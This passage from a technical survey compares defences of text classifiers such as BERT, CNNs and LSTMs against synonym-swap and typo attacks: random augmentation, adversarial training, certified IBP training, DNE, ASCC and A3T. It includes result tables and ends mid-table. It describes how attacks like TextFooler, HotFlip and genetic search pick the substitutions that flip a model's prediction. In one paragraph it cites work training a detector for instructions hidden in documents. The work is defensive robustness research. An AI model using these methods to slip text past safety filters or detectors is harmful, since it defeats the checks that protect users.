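In Ivgi and Berant's version, half of each batch is original texts and half is altered texts. The second term would equal the worst-case loss if the attack always found the most harmful text, but practical attacks are heuristic, so this term too is only a lower bound on it. The search can be simple. One of their variants draws 1,000 random altered texts per example and keeps the one that most reduces the probability of the correct label.

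### How much of the space do samples reach?

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the texts in a perturbation space fools the model. The probability that $K$ independent random samples include at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

| Share of variants that fool the model | $K = 4$ | $K = 12$ | $K = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 72% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0004% | 0.0012% | 0.0064% |

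The size of the space does not appear in the formula, but a larger space allows $p$ to be much smaller. If a tenth of the texts fool the model, a few dozen samples will almost certainly include one, even in a space of $10^{31}$ texts. In a space of 28 texts, about the average for SST-2, a single text that fools the model makes $p$ equal to 1/28. A dozen draws with replacement then cover about ten different texts and have a 35% chance of including that one. With five such texts in the space, the chance of including at least one is 91%. For the median IMDB review, $p$ would be only $10^{-25}$ even if a million texts fooled the model.

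An experiment by Ivgi and Berant indicates that $p$ can be very small in practice. The ordinary BERT model that kept 49.9% accuracy on IMDB against the search with backtracking kept 73.1% when the attacker tried 2,000 random variants of each review. The random attack therefore missed existing errors on at least 23% of the reviews. If $p$ had exceeded 0.15% on one of these reviews, the random attack would have had at least a 95% chance of finding an error. At that value of $p$, a dozen training samples include an error less than 2% of the time.

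### Why a few samples might still be enough

Counting uncovered texts does not account for the way networks generalise. A model trained on thousands of reviews with "movie" in place of "film" does not need to be trained on every combination of that swap with other changes.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, give this idea a precise form. If a model's output varies smoothly with its word vectors, and synonyms have similar vectors, a first-order approximation turns the effect of many replacements into a sum. For a model with score $s$,

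$$s(\tilde x) \approx s(x) + \sum_i \big(\phi(\tilde x_i) - \phi(x_i)\big) \cdot \nabla_i s(x)$$

where $\nabla_i s(x)$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the vector of word $i$. Each term depends on one position only. For Ivgi and Berant's average IMDB review, some 350 single-word effects would determine the scores of all $10^{64}$ variants.

A few random samples show the model most of these single replacements. If a synonym set contains five words and the sampler picks each with equal probability, a particular substitute has a 59% chance of appearing at least once in four samples and a 93% chance in twelve. Each sample also changes many words at once, so it provides information about the effects of many replacements.

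The approximation is limited because, as Lei and colleagues point out, activations such as ReLU are not smooth and the vectors of synonyms may lie quite far apart. But augmentation can fail even where the effects add up exactly.

### Many small effects in one direction

Suppose a positive review scores 3.0 and has 100 replaceable words with one substitute each. Fifty of the substitutes lower the score by 0.1 and the other fifty raise it by 0.1. A random variant changes about half the words, and the effects mostly cancel, so its score usually lies between 2 and 4. About one variant in seven billion scores below zero. The chance that 64 random samples include such a variant is roughly one in a hundred million.

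An attacker chooses which words to replace instead of picking them at random. Replacing 31 of the harmful words brings the score to $-0.1$, and replacing all fifty brings it to $-2.0$. The worst-case loss is 2.13, but the average loss on random variants is about 0.05, so training on them has little to correct.

Additivity gave reason to hope that few samples would be enough, but it also makes attacks easy, as it does for any classifier that adds up one score per word. Finding the best combination of replacements is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Lei and colleagues show that greedy search still reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best attainable value if the effects have diminishing returns. Diminishing returns means that a replacement never adds more harm after other replacements than it would have added before them. They prove this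 property for two simplified text networks, a CNN without dropout or softmax and a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number.

The cancellation is a general feature of random noise in many dimensions. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, study linear classifiers trained on points to which someone has added random noise of length $r$. They ask how large a margin, the distance from the original points to the decision boundary, the artificial points can guarantee for every linear classifier that fits them. With $N$ artificial points in $d$ dimensions, the guaranteed margin is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no larger than

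$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N + 2 \ln (1/\delta)}{d}}$$

For the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors that Jia and colleagues use, a million points guarantee at most 35% of $r$ at $\delta = 0.01$. The number of points needed to get close to $r$ grows exponentially with $d$. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, so random points hardly ever lie in the direction where the boundary is near.

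Rajput and colleagues also show that the required number of points grows only polynomially if the noise is much longer than the desired margin but still short enough to keep the classes separable. This is hard to apply to synonyms, because samples taken further from the original word soon stop being synonyms. Another of their theorems covers a case closer to an attack, in which the points are placed using knowledge of the best boundary. In that case, $d + 1$ points are enough for the best possible margin.

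The IMDB experiments of Jia and colleagues fit this account. They counted how many words the genetic attack had to change before a CNN made an error. Certifiably robust training nearly eliminated the errors that took many changes, but random augmentation did not.

### Why offline examples go stale

An attack picks replacements that all push the classifier's output in the same direction, so their effects don't cancel out. But it finds the weaknesses of the model it attacks, and retraining produces a different model, which may have different weaknesses.

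In the 100-word example, an attack can stop once it has made 31 harmful substitutions, because the score is then $-0.1$. Suppose retraining on this text shrinks the effect of each of those substitutions from 0.1 to 0.06. The text now scores 1.14, and the new model classifies it correctly. But the other 19 harmful substitutions still lower the score by 0.1 each. An attacker who makes all fifty brings the score down to $-0.76$, so the model is still not robust at that review.

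In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) collected 1,000 IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered so that an ordinarily trained BERT misclassified them. A second BERT, trained against Yoo and Qi's own attack, classified 94.0% of these reviews correctly. But when they ran TextFooler against this second model directly, 66.0% of its attempts succeeded. Adversarial texts made against an earlier model are therefore a poor test of robustness, and for the same reason they are poor training data once the model has adapted to them.

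Online training avoids this problem by searching again, and Ivgi and Berant found that it gave higher accuracy under attack than offline training on all three of their datasets. But the search may not need to run at every step. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2024) observed that the perturbations for a training text were similar from one epoch to the next, and they used earlier perturbations as the starting point for new ones. This suggests that examples gradually become less useful, though the result may not fully apply to synonyms because their perturbations shift word vectors rather than replace words.

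### Making online training affordable

Jia and colleagues did not try online training because running a search at each step would have been prohibitively slow. Ivgi and Berant did try it, with a search budget of 1,000 queries per text. The table shows how many times longer training took than ordinary training:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation, 4 samples | 3.8 | 4.5 |
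| Random augmentation, 12 samples | 6.3 | 11.5 |
| Offline, TextFooler | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| Offline, search with backtracking | 5.4 | 60.0 |
| Online, TextFooler | 3.9 | 58.0 |
| Online, random search | 14.8 | 249.3 |
| Online, search with backtracking | 21.1 | 270.7 |

Long reviews account for most of the computation. TextFooler queries the classifier once per word just to rank the words. Yoo and Qi get the ranking from a single forward and backward pass, using the size of the loss gradient at each word vector. They also compare sentence meanings with a smaller network, which needs a tenth of the memory of the one it replaces. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds. It took 8,760 seconds with the gradient ranking, and Yoo and Qi's complete attack took 5,988.

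Even at that speed, attacking all 20,000 of their training reviews would take about 33 hours per epoch on the same hardware. They save further time by producing altered texts once before each epoch instead of at every step, and only for 20% of the training data. In their tests on IMDB, 20% gave a more robust model than larger shares. If the attack fails to make the model misclassify a review, they attack another one instead.

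The fast gradient projection method goes further and uses the gradient to choose the synonyms as well. It comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, and relies on the same first-order approximation as the argument for generalisation. With $\phi(w)$ for the vector of a word, it works as follows:

1. Compute the synonym set of every word from the original text.
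2. Run backpropagation once to get the gradient of the loss at each word, $\nabla_i f$.
3. Estimate the harm of each synonym $\hat w$ at position $i$ as $(\phi(\hat w) - \phi(x_i)) \cdot \nabla_i f$, that is, how far the replacement moves the word vector in the direction of the gradient, times the gradient's length.
4. Make the replacement with the highest estimate. If the label changes and the attack has replaced less than a quarter of the words, stop. Otherwise return to step 2 with the altered text.

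For one round on a long review, this method needs one backward pass, while a greedy attack that tests every synonym needs hundreds of queries. Attacking an LSTM on 200 news articles took 29 seconds with this method, 643 seconds with a query-based greedy attack, and 47,142 seconds (about 13 hours) with an improved genetic algorithm.

The speed has a price, because an estimated effect can be wrong. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, an LSTM kept 17.0% accuracy under the gradient method and 5.5% under the genetic algorithm. A weaker attack during training means a lower estimate that sits further below the worst-case loss. Wang and colleagues attack the current parameters throughout training and minimise

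$$\tfrac{1}{2} f(x, y; \theta) + \tfrac{1}{2} f(x_{\text{adv}}, y; \theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \lVert F(x) - F(x_{\text{adv}}) \rVert$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered text and $F$ lists the model's scores for all classes. The last term penalises any difference between the scores of the two texts, even if the model classifies both correctly. In the 100-word example, such a penalty would push all the harmful effects in the altered text towards zero, whereas the ordinary loss has little effect once the text is safely on the right side.

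Other methods shift the word vectors by gradient steps instead of substituting words. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) reports that researchers often attribute the limited success of these methods to the shifted vectors, which may not represent real adversarial texts. The inequality at the start of this section also doesn't apply to these methods, because a shifted vector can lie outside the perturbation space, so its loss can be higher or lower than that of the worst permitted text. Some methods keep the vectors inside the convex hull of the synonyms' vectors, which rules out the most implausible vectors, but most points in the hull still match no word.

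### Text from translation and language models

Augmented text can come from translation instead of a synonym list. Yoo and Qi translated training texts into German and back, added the results to the training data, and attacked the trained models with synonyms. On IMDB, back-translation reduced the success rate of their attack on BERT from 42.9% to 33.1%, while training against the attack itself reduced it to 12.7%. On shorter film reviews, back-translation reduced the rate only from 20.9% to 19.2%.

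Language models can now produce such rewrites in bulk. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) uses one to train a detector of instructions that attackers hide in documents. The language model receives each instruction with its document and rewrites the instruction three times in each of seven styles. The researchers generate this corpus once, before training the detector, and reuse it for all settings. The rewrites are more varied than synonym swaps, but they do not target the detector's current weaknesses, which is the main limitation of a fixed corpus.

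Evidence that training on paraphrases protects against word replacement is weak so far. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examines models that score texts, such as the rerankers that order search results. Stronger training on paraphrases had weak and inconsistent effects on robustness, and sometimes made rerankers more vulnerable to simple manipulations and to word swaps chosen with gradients. Training on the word swaps themselves consistently improved resistance to swaps, including those proposed by a language model.

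Access to the attack's own code may not be enough either. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a competition to detect machine-generated text in which teams could generate as many attacked texts as they liked. Many attacks were easy to defend against, but synonym replacement remained one of the three hardest, with a score of 61.3%. The organisers' explanation is that simple preprocessing cannot undo a synonym swap, so a detector has to learn what the altered text looks like, and that text often differs considerably from ordinary machine output.

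## Which did better when both were trained on the same task?

Jia and colleagues trained the same networks with random augmentation and with certifiably robust training, then attacked both. Certifiably robust training did better on both tasks, by 32 to 40 points on film reviews and by 3 to 7 points on single sentences. Two later methods, which search for harmful blends of synonyms during training, scored even higher under attack on film reviews, but without a proof of robustness.

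### The experiment

For the first task, IMDB, Jia and colleagues used the bag-of-words model, the CNN and the LSTM. The second task used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and the classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The attacker may change only the second sentence. For this task, they used a bag-of-words model and an attention model that compares each word of one sentence with the words of the other.

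They trained each network in three ways: on the original texts, with four randomly altered copies of each text added ($K = 4$), and on the IBP bound. Learning rate, dropout and the other shared settings were the same for all three. Training stopped when the score on held-out texts no longer improved, measured as clean accuracy for ordinary training, accuracy on the augmented held-out set for augmentation, and certified accuracy for IBP training.

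The genetic attack kept a population of 60 altered texts and ran for 40 rounds, twice as many as in Alzantot and colleagues' original experiment. Jia and colleagues attacked 1,000 random IMDB test reviews and all 9,824 SNLI test pairs. The table shows attack accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it, both in per cent.

| Task and model | Ordinary training | Random augmentation | Certifiably robust training |
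|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

In every row, the certifiably trained model's certified accuracy is higher than the augmented model's accuracy under the genetic attack. A stronger attack could only lower the augmented model's score, so the ranking does not depend on how good the attack is. For the IMDB CNN, robust accuracy is at least 74.2% after certifiably robust training and at most 35.2% after augmentation. The smallest proven advantage is 1.6 points, for the attention model on SNLI (72.4% against 70.8%). The augmented models' near-zero certified accuracy is much harder to interpret, since it could come from errors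 or from loose bounds.

Some citations of this experiment may give other numbers. The abstract of Jia and colleagues on the ACL Anthology, an online archive of language-processing papers, gives 12% for ordinary training and 41% for augmentation on IMDB. Neither figure appears in the tables. The abstract in the published PDF gives 8% and 35%, which match the CNN's results.

### Why augmentation did so much better on single sentences

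IMDB reviews average about 263 words, while the sentence an attacker may change in SNLI has about eight. Length matters because random changes partly cancel out, so the gap between their effect and that of an attacker's chosen changes grows with the number of replaceable words.

In the earlier example, half of the substitutes lower the review's score by $e$ and the other half raise it by $e$. If the review instead has $n$ replaceable words, the scores of random copies have a standard deviation of $e\sqrt{n}/2$. The worst text scores $en/2$ below the original, which is $\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations.

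A text with 100 replaceable words has $2^{100}$ variants, and the worst is ten standard deviations from the mean. With four replaceable words, there are only 16 variants, the worst is two standard deviations from the mean, and four random copies have a 23% chance of including it. Across a large training set, random copies therefore include the worst variant of many short sentences but almost never the worst variant of a long review.

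However, the tasks differ in more than length. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs and IMDB has about 20,000 training reviews, so four altered copies per example give roughly 2.2 million sentences for SNLI and 80,000 reviews for IMDB. The SNLI models were also less fragile to begin with, with about 40% accuracy under attack and no defence.

A comparison within text classification suggests the same. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained CNNs on randomly altered texts and averaged their predictions over random alterations at test time. Under a genetic attack, accuracy was 51.7% on news articles, which average 43 words, and 13.3% on IMDB reviews. Some of this difference could come from the task, because an article's topic (one of four) may be harder to disguise with synonyms than a reviewer's opinion.

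### The price in clean accuracy

Certifiably robust training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% for the CNN on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the bag-of-words model on SNLI. The LSTM's clean accuracy on IMDB fell further, from 89.8% after ordinary training to 76.8% after IBP training, according to Zhou and colleagues' table.

Whether certified training is worth the loss of accuracy on unattacked reviews depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share $q$ of incoming reviews has gone through an attack as effective as the genetic one. The ordinary CNN's overall accuracy is then $89(1-q) + 7.9q$ percent, and the certifiably trained CNN's is $81(1-q) + 75q$ percent. The two are equal at $q \approx 0.11$, so the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall if fewer than about one review in nine has been attacked. This comparison counts all mistakes equally, which would be wrong for a filter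 where one successful attack does great damage.

Jia and colleagues varied the weight $\kappa$ of the IBP bound from 0.01 to 1.0 and the number of random copies $K$ from 1 to 64, then measured the CNN's clean accuracy and attack accuracy on 1,000 development reviews. Raising $\kappa$ greatly increased attack accuracy with some loss of clean accuracy, so a developer can choose a balance between the two. Adding more random copies helped somewhat, but no value of $K$ brought attack accuracy close to that of certifiably robust training. Augmentation's weakness in the main experiment was therefore not just due to using only four copies.

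Another, much cruder way to get a guarantee is to give the same vector to all words connected by a chain of neighbours, even though the model then can't tell "good" from "terrible". No permitted substitution changes the model's input, so clean accuracy and robust accuracy are equal. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, report that this grouping method still reached 71.3% on IMDB. That is only 2.9 points below the certified accuracy of Jia and colleagues' best model, and above that of their other two. The main advantage of the IBP-trained CNN over grouping is on unmodified reviews, where it is about ten points more accurate.

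### Which errors remain

Jia and colleagues examined development reviews that a CNN classified correctly until the genetic attack altered them. Replacing a single word could change the ordinary CNN's prediction. It classified a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but the same review with "discovered" in place of "found" as positive. Other errors took many replacements, including 15 in a review where "The creature looked very cheesy" became "The creature seemed supremely dorky".

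Against the certifiably trained CNN, unlike the augmented one, the attack either succeeded after a couple of changes or did not succeed at all.

Before the attack, the certifiably trained CNN had given the correct class more than 70% confidence on only 14% of the reviews it got wrong under attack, compared with 92% for the ordinary CNN and 87% for the augmented one. If these shares also hold on the test set, the attack could overturn a confident, correct answer on about three quarters of all reviews with the ordinary CNN and about 1% with the certifiably trained one. Training on the bound narrows the range of possible scores, so mainly reviews close to the decision boundary remain vulnerable.

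### How far the design supports the conclusion

Certifiably robust training beat random augmentation on these networks, but Jia and colleagues left out online adversarial training, so their experiment doesn't show that certified training beats training on perturbed examples in general.

The networks are also small. Dong and colleagues' ordinarily trained BERT classified 92.2% of unmodified IMDB reviews correctly, so choosing the certified CNN over BERT would lower clean accuracy by about 11 points instead of 8. Researchers still use small networks, and Bouri and colleagues derived their 2026 method only for LSTMs and CNNs.

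Another possible objection is that the language-model filter restricts the attack but not the training. According to Zhou and colleagues, the filter removes 65% of the candidates on average. The IBP-trained model therefore gives up some accuracy to defend against texts that the attacker in this test can't submit.

Zhou and colleagues also ran the genetic attack without the filter, which lets the attacker choose from the wider set of substitutions that IBP training prepares for. The IBP-trained CNN fell from 75.0% with the filter to 70.9% without it, while the CNN with random replacement fell from 36.5% to 13.3%. The advantage of certifiably robust training had therefore looked smaller with the filter than it was without it.

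One comparison had the opposite result. In *Differentially Private Adversarial Robustness Through Randomized Perturbations*, Xu, Feyisetan and colleagues (2020) used a genetic attack that drew replacement words using a random procedure designed to protect privacy. The procedure favours words close to the original, and a parameter $\epsilon$ controls how strongly. At $\log \epsilon = 50$, a CNN trained with data augmentation kept 88.8% accuracy on IMDB, compared with 80.8% for an IBP-trained CNN.

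But their clean accuracies were 89.0% and 81.0%, so the attack lowered each model's accuracy by only 0.2 points. The gap between them was the usual loss of clean accuracy. At $\log \epsilon = 10$, where the attack reduced accuracy severely, the models scored 34.9% and 34.6%.

The design also favoured augmentation. Xu and colleagues generated the augmented training texts with the same procedure they used for the attack. The IBP model, however, was trained on Alzantot and colleagues' synonyms and then tested on words outside the boxes built from them. The result is therefore weak evidence about which method is better when both are trained for the attacker's perturbation space.

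### Adversarial training between the synonyms

A stronger rival to IBP comes from replacing its boxes with a smaller region. The convex hull of a synonym set contains all weighted averages of the synonyms' vectors:

$$\hat v_i = \sum_{w \in S(x,i)} \beta_{i,w}\, \phi(w), \qquad \beta_{i,w} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{w \in S(x,i)} \beta_{i,w} = 1$$

For "good" and "fine" in the earlier two-word example, the hull is the straight line between their vectors. The lowest value of the score $a + 2b - 0.75$ over the hulls of both words is 0.10, which is the true worst case, whereas the boxes gave $-0.10$. For any score that is linear in the word vectors, the worst point of a hull is an actual synonym.

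A neural network is not linear, and no rule for propagating a hull through many layers takes as little compute as IBP's. Zhou et al. and Dong et al. therefore use gradients to search the hull for harmful points during training. Both methods are thus a form of online adversarial training, applied to blends of words as well as to words. A search can miss the worst point, so the loss they minimise is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

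**Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE)**, from Zhou and colleagues, begins with random blends:

1. For each word, collect its synonyms and the synonyms of those synonyms. Draw random blending weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing shares that add up to one. The more distant words get at most half the expected weight of the direct synonyms.
2. Adjust the weights in several small gradient steps that increase the loss.
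3. Train on the blended text after every step, with the original label.
4. At test time, blend each word of the incoming text with its own synonyms at random, 16 times in the main experiments. Average the predictions, giving more weight to confident ones.

Step 1 includes the more distant words because the attacker acts before step 4. If the attacker has changed "film" to "movie", the classifier blends "movie" with its synonyms, some of which may not be synonyms of "film". Removing the distant words from training lowered accuracy on IMDB under the unfiltered genetic attack by 45.0 points, from 75.4%. Removing the gradient steps instead lowered it by 34.6 points, so random blending alone is a much weaker defence. Using one prediction rather than the average lowered it by 9.4 points.

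**Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC)**, from Dong and colleagues, looks for blends that stay close to real words:

1. Assign a number to every synonym and pass the numbers through a softmax, so that the weights are always valid.
2. Take ten gradient steps that increase the difference between the model's predicted probabilities for the original text and for the blended text. Subtract a penalty proportional to the average entropy of the weights, $-\sum_w \beta_{i,w} \ln \beta_{i,w}$. This entropy is zero when one word has all the weight.
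3. Update the network and the word vectors to reduce the ordinary loss plus four times the difference in predictions.

The penalty helps most against PWWS, a greedy attack that chooses words by their influence on the prediction. Under PWWS, a CNN for IMDB had 75.7% accuracy with the penalty and 61.6% without it. Under the genetic attack, the gain was only 3.1 points.

The table compares both methods with IBP on IMDB, under the genetic attack with the language-model filter. In the "adversarial training" baseline, Zhou and colleagues add adversarial examples during training.

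| Results from | Training | CNN, clean | CNN, attacked | LSTM, clean | LSTM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | IBP | 79.6 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 64.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Adversarial training | 87.0 | 76.0 | 85.6 | 56.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues | DNE | 87.9 | 81.2 | 88.2 | 80.5 |
| Dong and colleagues | IBP | 81.0 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 64.7 |
| Dong and colleagues | ASCC | 81.7 | 78.2 | 82.5 | 79.0 |

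DNE and ASCC score higher than IBP in every column, and the difference is largest for the LSTM, where IBP's bounds are loosest. Even the adversarial-training baseline matches IBP on the CNN under attack, and its clean accuracy is more than seven points higher. On the bag-of-words model, it reaches 80.0% under attack, compared with 70.5% for IBP. Augmentation therefore did poorly in Jia and colleagues' experiment largely because they chose the altered texts at random.

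The advantage is smaller on short texts. For the bag-of-words model on SNLI, ASCC reached 76.3% under the genetic attack and IBP reached 75.0%, but ASCC's clean accuracy was lower, at 77.2% against 79.4%. On news articles, the IBP-trained CNN outperformed DNE under the filtered attack, 86.7% to 85.9%.

In both papers, the IBP figures under the filtered genetic attack match Jia and colleagues' to the decimal, which suggests that neither group measured them again. If so, the methods may have been tested on different random samples of 1,000 reviews. Chance alone could then produce a difference of up to about 3.7 points, enough to explain ASCC's lead on the CNN (78.2% against 75.0%) but not its 14-point lead on the LSTM.

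Much of ASCC's effect comes from the word vectors. Dong and colleagues froze the vectors from an ASCC-trained model and used them to train a new LSTM on the original texts with no other defence. The new LSTM kept 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for the same network with GloVe vectors. IBP training similarly benefits from its learned word layer, but ASCC can move each word's vector separately.

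ASCC also makes BERT more robust, but much less accurate on unmodified reviews. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, while its clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%, below that of the certifiably trained CNN.

None of the DNE or ASCC results comes with a proof. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, the published version of the DNE paper, that the method provides no certified lower bounds. DNE's random blending may also hinder the attack without making the model more robust, because the same text can receive a different score each time the attack submits it.

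DNE's lead over IBP is therefore less secure than IBP's lead over random augmentation. The robust accuracy of Jia and colleagues' CNN is between 74.2% and 75.0%, but for the DNE-trained CNN the genetic attack gives only an upper bound of 81.2%. If a better attack found errors on another 8% of the reviews, the ranking of the two CNNs would reverse. Reversing the ranking of the LSTMs would take errors on another 18%.

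## What does a gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy mean?

Jia and colleagues trained a CNN on randomly altered film reviews. Its robust accuracy is somewhere between its certified accuracy of 0.3% and its attack accuracy of 35.2%. Out of 1,000 test reviews, the genetic attack failed to find an error in 352, and IBP certified 3 of those. For the other 349, IBP could not rule out an error that the attack had missed.

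The model may be fragile on most of those 349 reviews, and the attack may have missed this because it tried only a tiny fraction of each review's variants. Or the model may be robust on most of them, with IBP's bounds too loose to prove it. Jia and colleagues mention both possibilities without choosing between them. The model may also be fragile on some of the reviews and robust on others, so its robust accuracy on this sample could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. For the certifiably trained CNN, only 8 reviews lie between the two bounds, so it makes little difference which explanation is right.

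Jia and colleagues used attack accuracy to compare different amounts of augmentation, because IBP's bounds may be loose for models that were not trained with them. This avoids underestimating an augmented model's robustness because of loose bounds, but it may overestimate it if the attack is weak.

### Two models with the same interval

A small example shows that a model can be robust without a certificate. It uses the earlier word vectors, with "good" at $(1.0, 0.2)$, "fine" at $(0.6, 0.4)$, "film" at $(0.1, 0.1)$ and "movie" at $(0.1, 0.3)$. Two models each average the vectors of a two-word text to get $(a, b)$. The first computes the score $a + b - 0.55$, and the second computes $a - b - 0.05$. Both should classify "good film" as positive, which means a score above zero.

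| Text | $a + b - 0.55$ | $a - b - 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| good film | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| good movie | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| fine film | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| fine movie | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| IBP interval | [−0.05, 0.35] | [−0.05, 0.35] |

The model with the score $a + b - 0.55$ classifies all four texts correctly. IBP still can't certify it, because the box contains the average $(0.35, 0.15)$, which scores $-0.05$ but belongs to no text. The model with the score $a - b - 0.05$ has the same interval, but it misclassifies "fine movie".

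An attack that tried only single replacements wouldn't distinguish the models either. It would get scores of 0.25 and 0.05 from both and find no error. Both models would withstand the attack and fail the proof, although only one is robust. Telling them apart requires trying the fourth text.

### Trying every text

Huang and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They trained shallow CNNs in four ways, attacked them, and then ran them on every permitted variant of every test text. The synonyms came from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and had to match the original word's part of speech. In separate experiments, the networks read texts letter by letter, and the attacker simulated typing errors by replacing characters with their neighbours on an American keyboard.

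The attack was HotFlip, which uses the network's gradient to estimate how much each replacement would increase the loss. Huang and colleagues also used HotFlip for online adversarial training, so the adversarially trained networks faced the same attack in training and testing. For random augmentation, they drew a random permitted variant of each training text and gave its loss the same weight as the original's.

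The table shows clean, attack and exhaustive accuracy in per cent. The attacker could make up to three changes to each SST sentence and two to each news article.

| Training | SST, synonyms | SST, typos | News, typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 |
| Random augmentation | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0 |
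| Adversarial training | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 |
| IBP | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 |

The large gaps come from typos, not synonyms. With synonyms, HotFlip missed errors on at most 2.2% of the test sentences, so attack accuracy was a good estimate of robust accuracy for all four kinds of training. With typos in SST sentences, the adversarially trained network had the highest attack accuracy, 74.9%, but its exhaustive accuracy was 25.8%. About two thirds of the sentences that withstood the attack had an error somewhere in their perturbation space. The IBP-trained network had no measurable gap.

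Adversarial training made the network somewhat more robust to typos, but attack accuracy greatly overstated the gain. Attack accuracy was 38.4 points higher than with ordinary training, while exhaustive accuracy was 15.5 points higher. On news articles, however, attack accuracy understated the gain, rising by only 10.1 points while exhaustive accuracy rose by 16.5.

Huang and colleagues relate the larger gaps to the size of the perturbation space. With up to three synonym replacements, no SST test sentence has more than 5,136 variants. With typos, the largest number is 1,436,026. This figure follows from the rules, because each character has only one permitted replacement. A sentence with $n$ replaceable characters therefore has

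$$1 + n + \binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{3}$$

variants with up to three typos, and $n = 205$ gives exactly 1,436,026.

The number of variants cannot be the only cause of the gap. A news article has up to 260,282 variants with two typos, far more than synonym swaps produce for any SST sentence, yet the adversarially trained network's gap on news was only 3.9 points. Two typos change a smaller share of a long article than three typos do of a short sentence, which may explain why the network made fewer errors for the attack to miss.

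HotFlip missed some errors that take only one synonym replacement. One network classified a sentence about a romp "that hollywood too rarely provides" as positive, but as negative when "gives" replaced "provides". Replacing "loudly" with "aloud" changed another prediction from negative to positive. No SST sentence has more than 49 variants with at most one synonym replacement, so an attacker who tried them all would have found both errors.

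The small gap on SST synonyms can't be assumed to hold for Jia and colleagues' 349 film reviews. The SST sentences had so few synonym variants that there were few errors HotFlip could miss. It missed more as the cap on the number of synonym replacements rose, with attack accuracy levelling off while enumeration kept finding errors. Jia and colleagues' reviews have far more variants and no cap, but the attack was also different.

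### Searching some changes and bounding others

The gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy can also be large when the attacker combines synonym replacement with other changes. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, 2020) let the attacker combine synonyms with deleted and repeated words. Their training method, A3T, searches for harmful examples of some changes and computes bounds for others.

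They describe the attacker's options as a list of transformations $T_i$, each with a cap $\delta_i$:

$$S = \{(T_1, \delta_1), \dots, (T_n, \delta_n)\}$$

Each transformation has a pattern that identifies the parts of a text it may change and a rule that lists the possible replacements. For example, one transformation deletes stop words such as "the" and "are", and another replaces words with their synonyms. The perturbation space contains every text you can produce by applying each transformation no more times than its cap allows, without changing the same part of the original twice.

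A3T trains on each text as follows:

1. Split the transformations into a set for search and a set for bounds. Zhang and colleagues make this choice by hand. In the word experiments, they search over deletions and repetitions and compute bounds for synonyms.
2. Search the texts that the first set permits, and keep the $k$ most harmful.
3. Around each of these texts, build a region that contains everything the second set could do to it, using a generalised form of Huang and colleagues' simplex.
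4. Propagate the regions through the network with IBP and train on the largest resulting loss.

The split is useful because deleting or repeating a word shifts every later word by one position, and the construction covers only changes that preserve the length of the text. Replacing a word with a synonym preserves the length, so synonym substitutions fit easily into the region.

The loss in step 4 can be lower than the true worst-case loss because the search can miss the most harmful deletion, or higher because the region contains points that match no text. A3T's training loss therefore gives no guarantee, and Zhang and colleagues judge the finished networks by exhaustive accuracy.

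They tested two versions, one that searches with HotFlip and one that tries every text the transformations in the search set permit. The table gives clean, attack and exhaustive accuracy on SST-2, in per cent. In the word experiment, the attacker could delete up to two stop words, repeat up to two words and replace up to two with synonyms. In the character experiment, the attacker could insert one character beside a character from a neighbouring key on the keyboard, and replace one character with one from a neighbouring key.

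| Training | Words | Characters |
|---|---|---|
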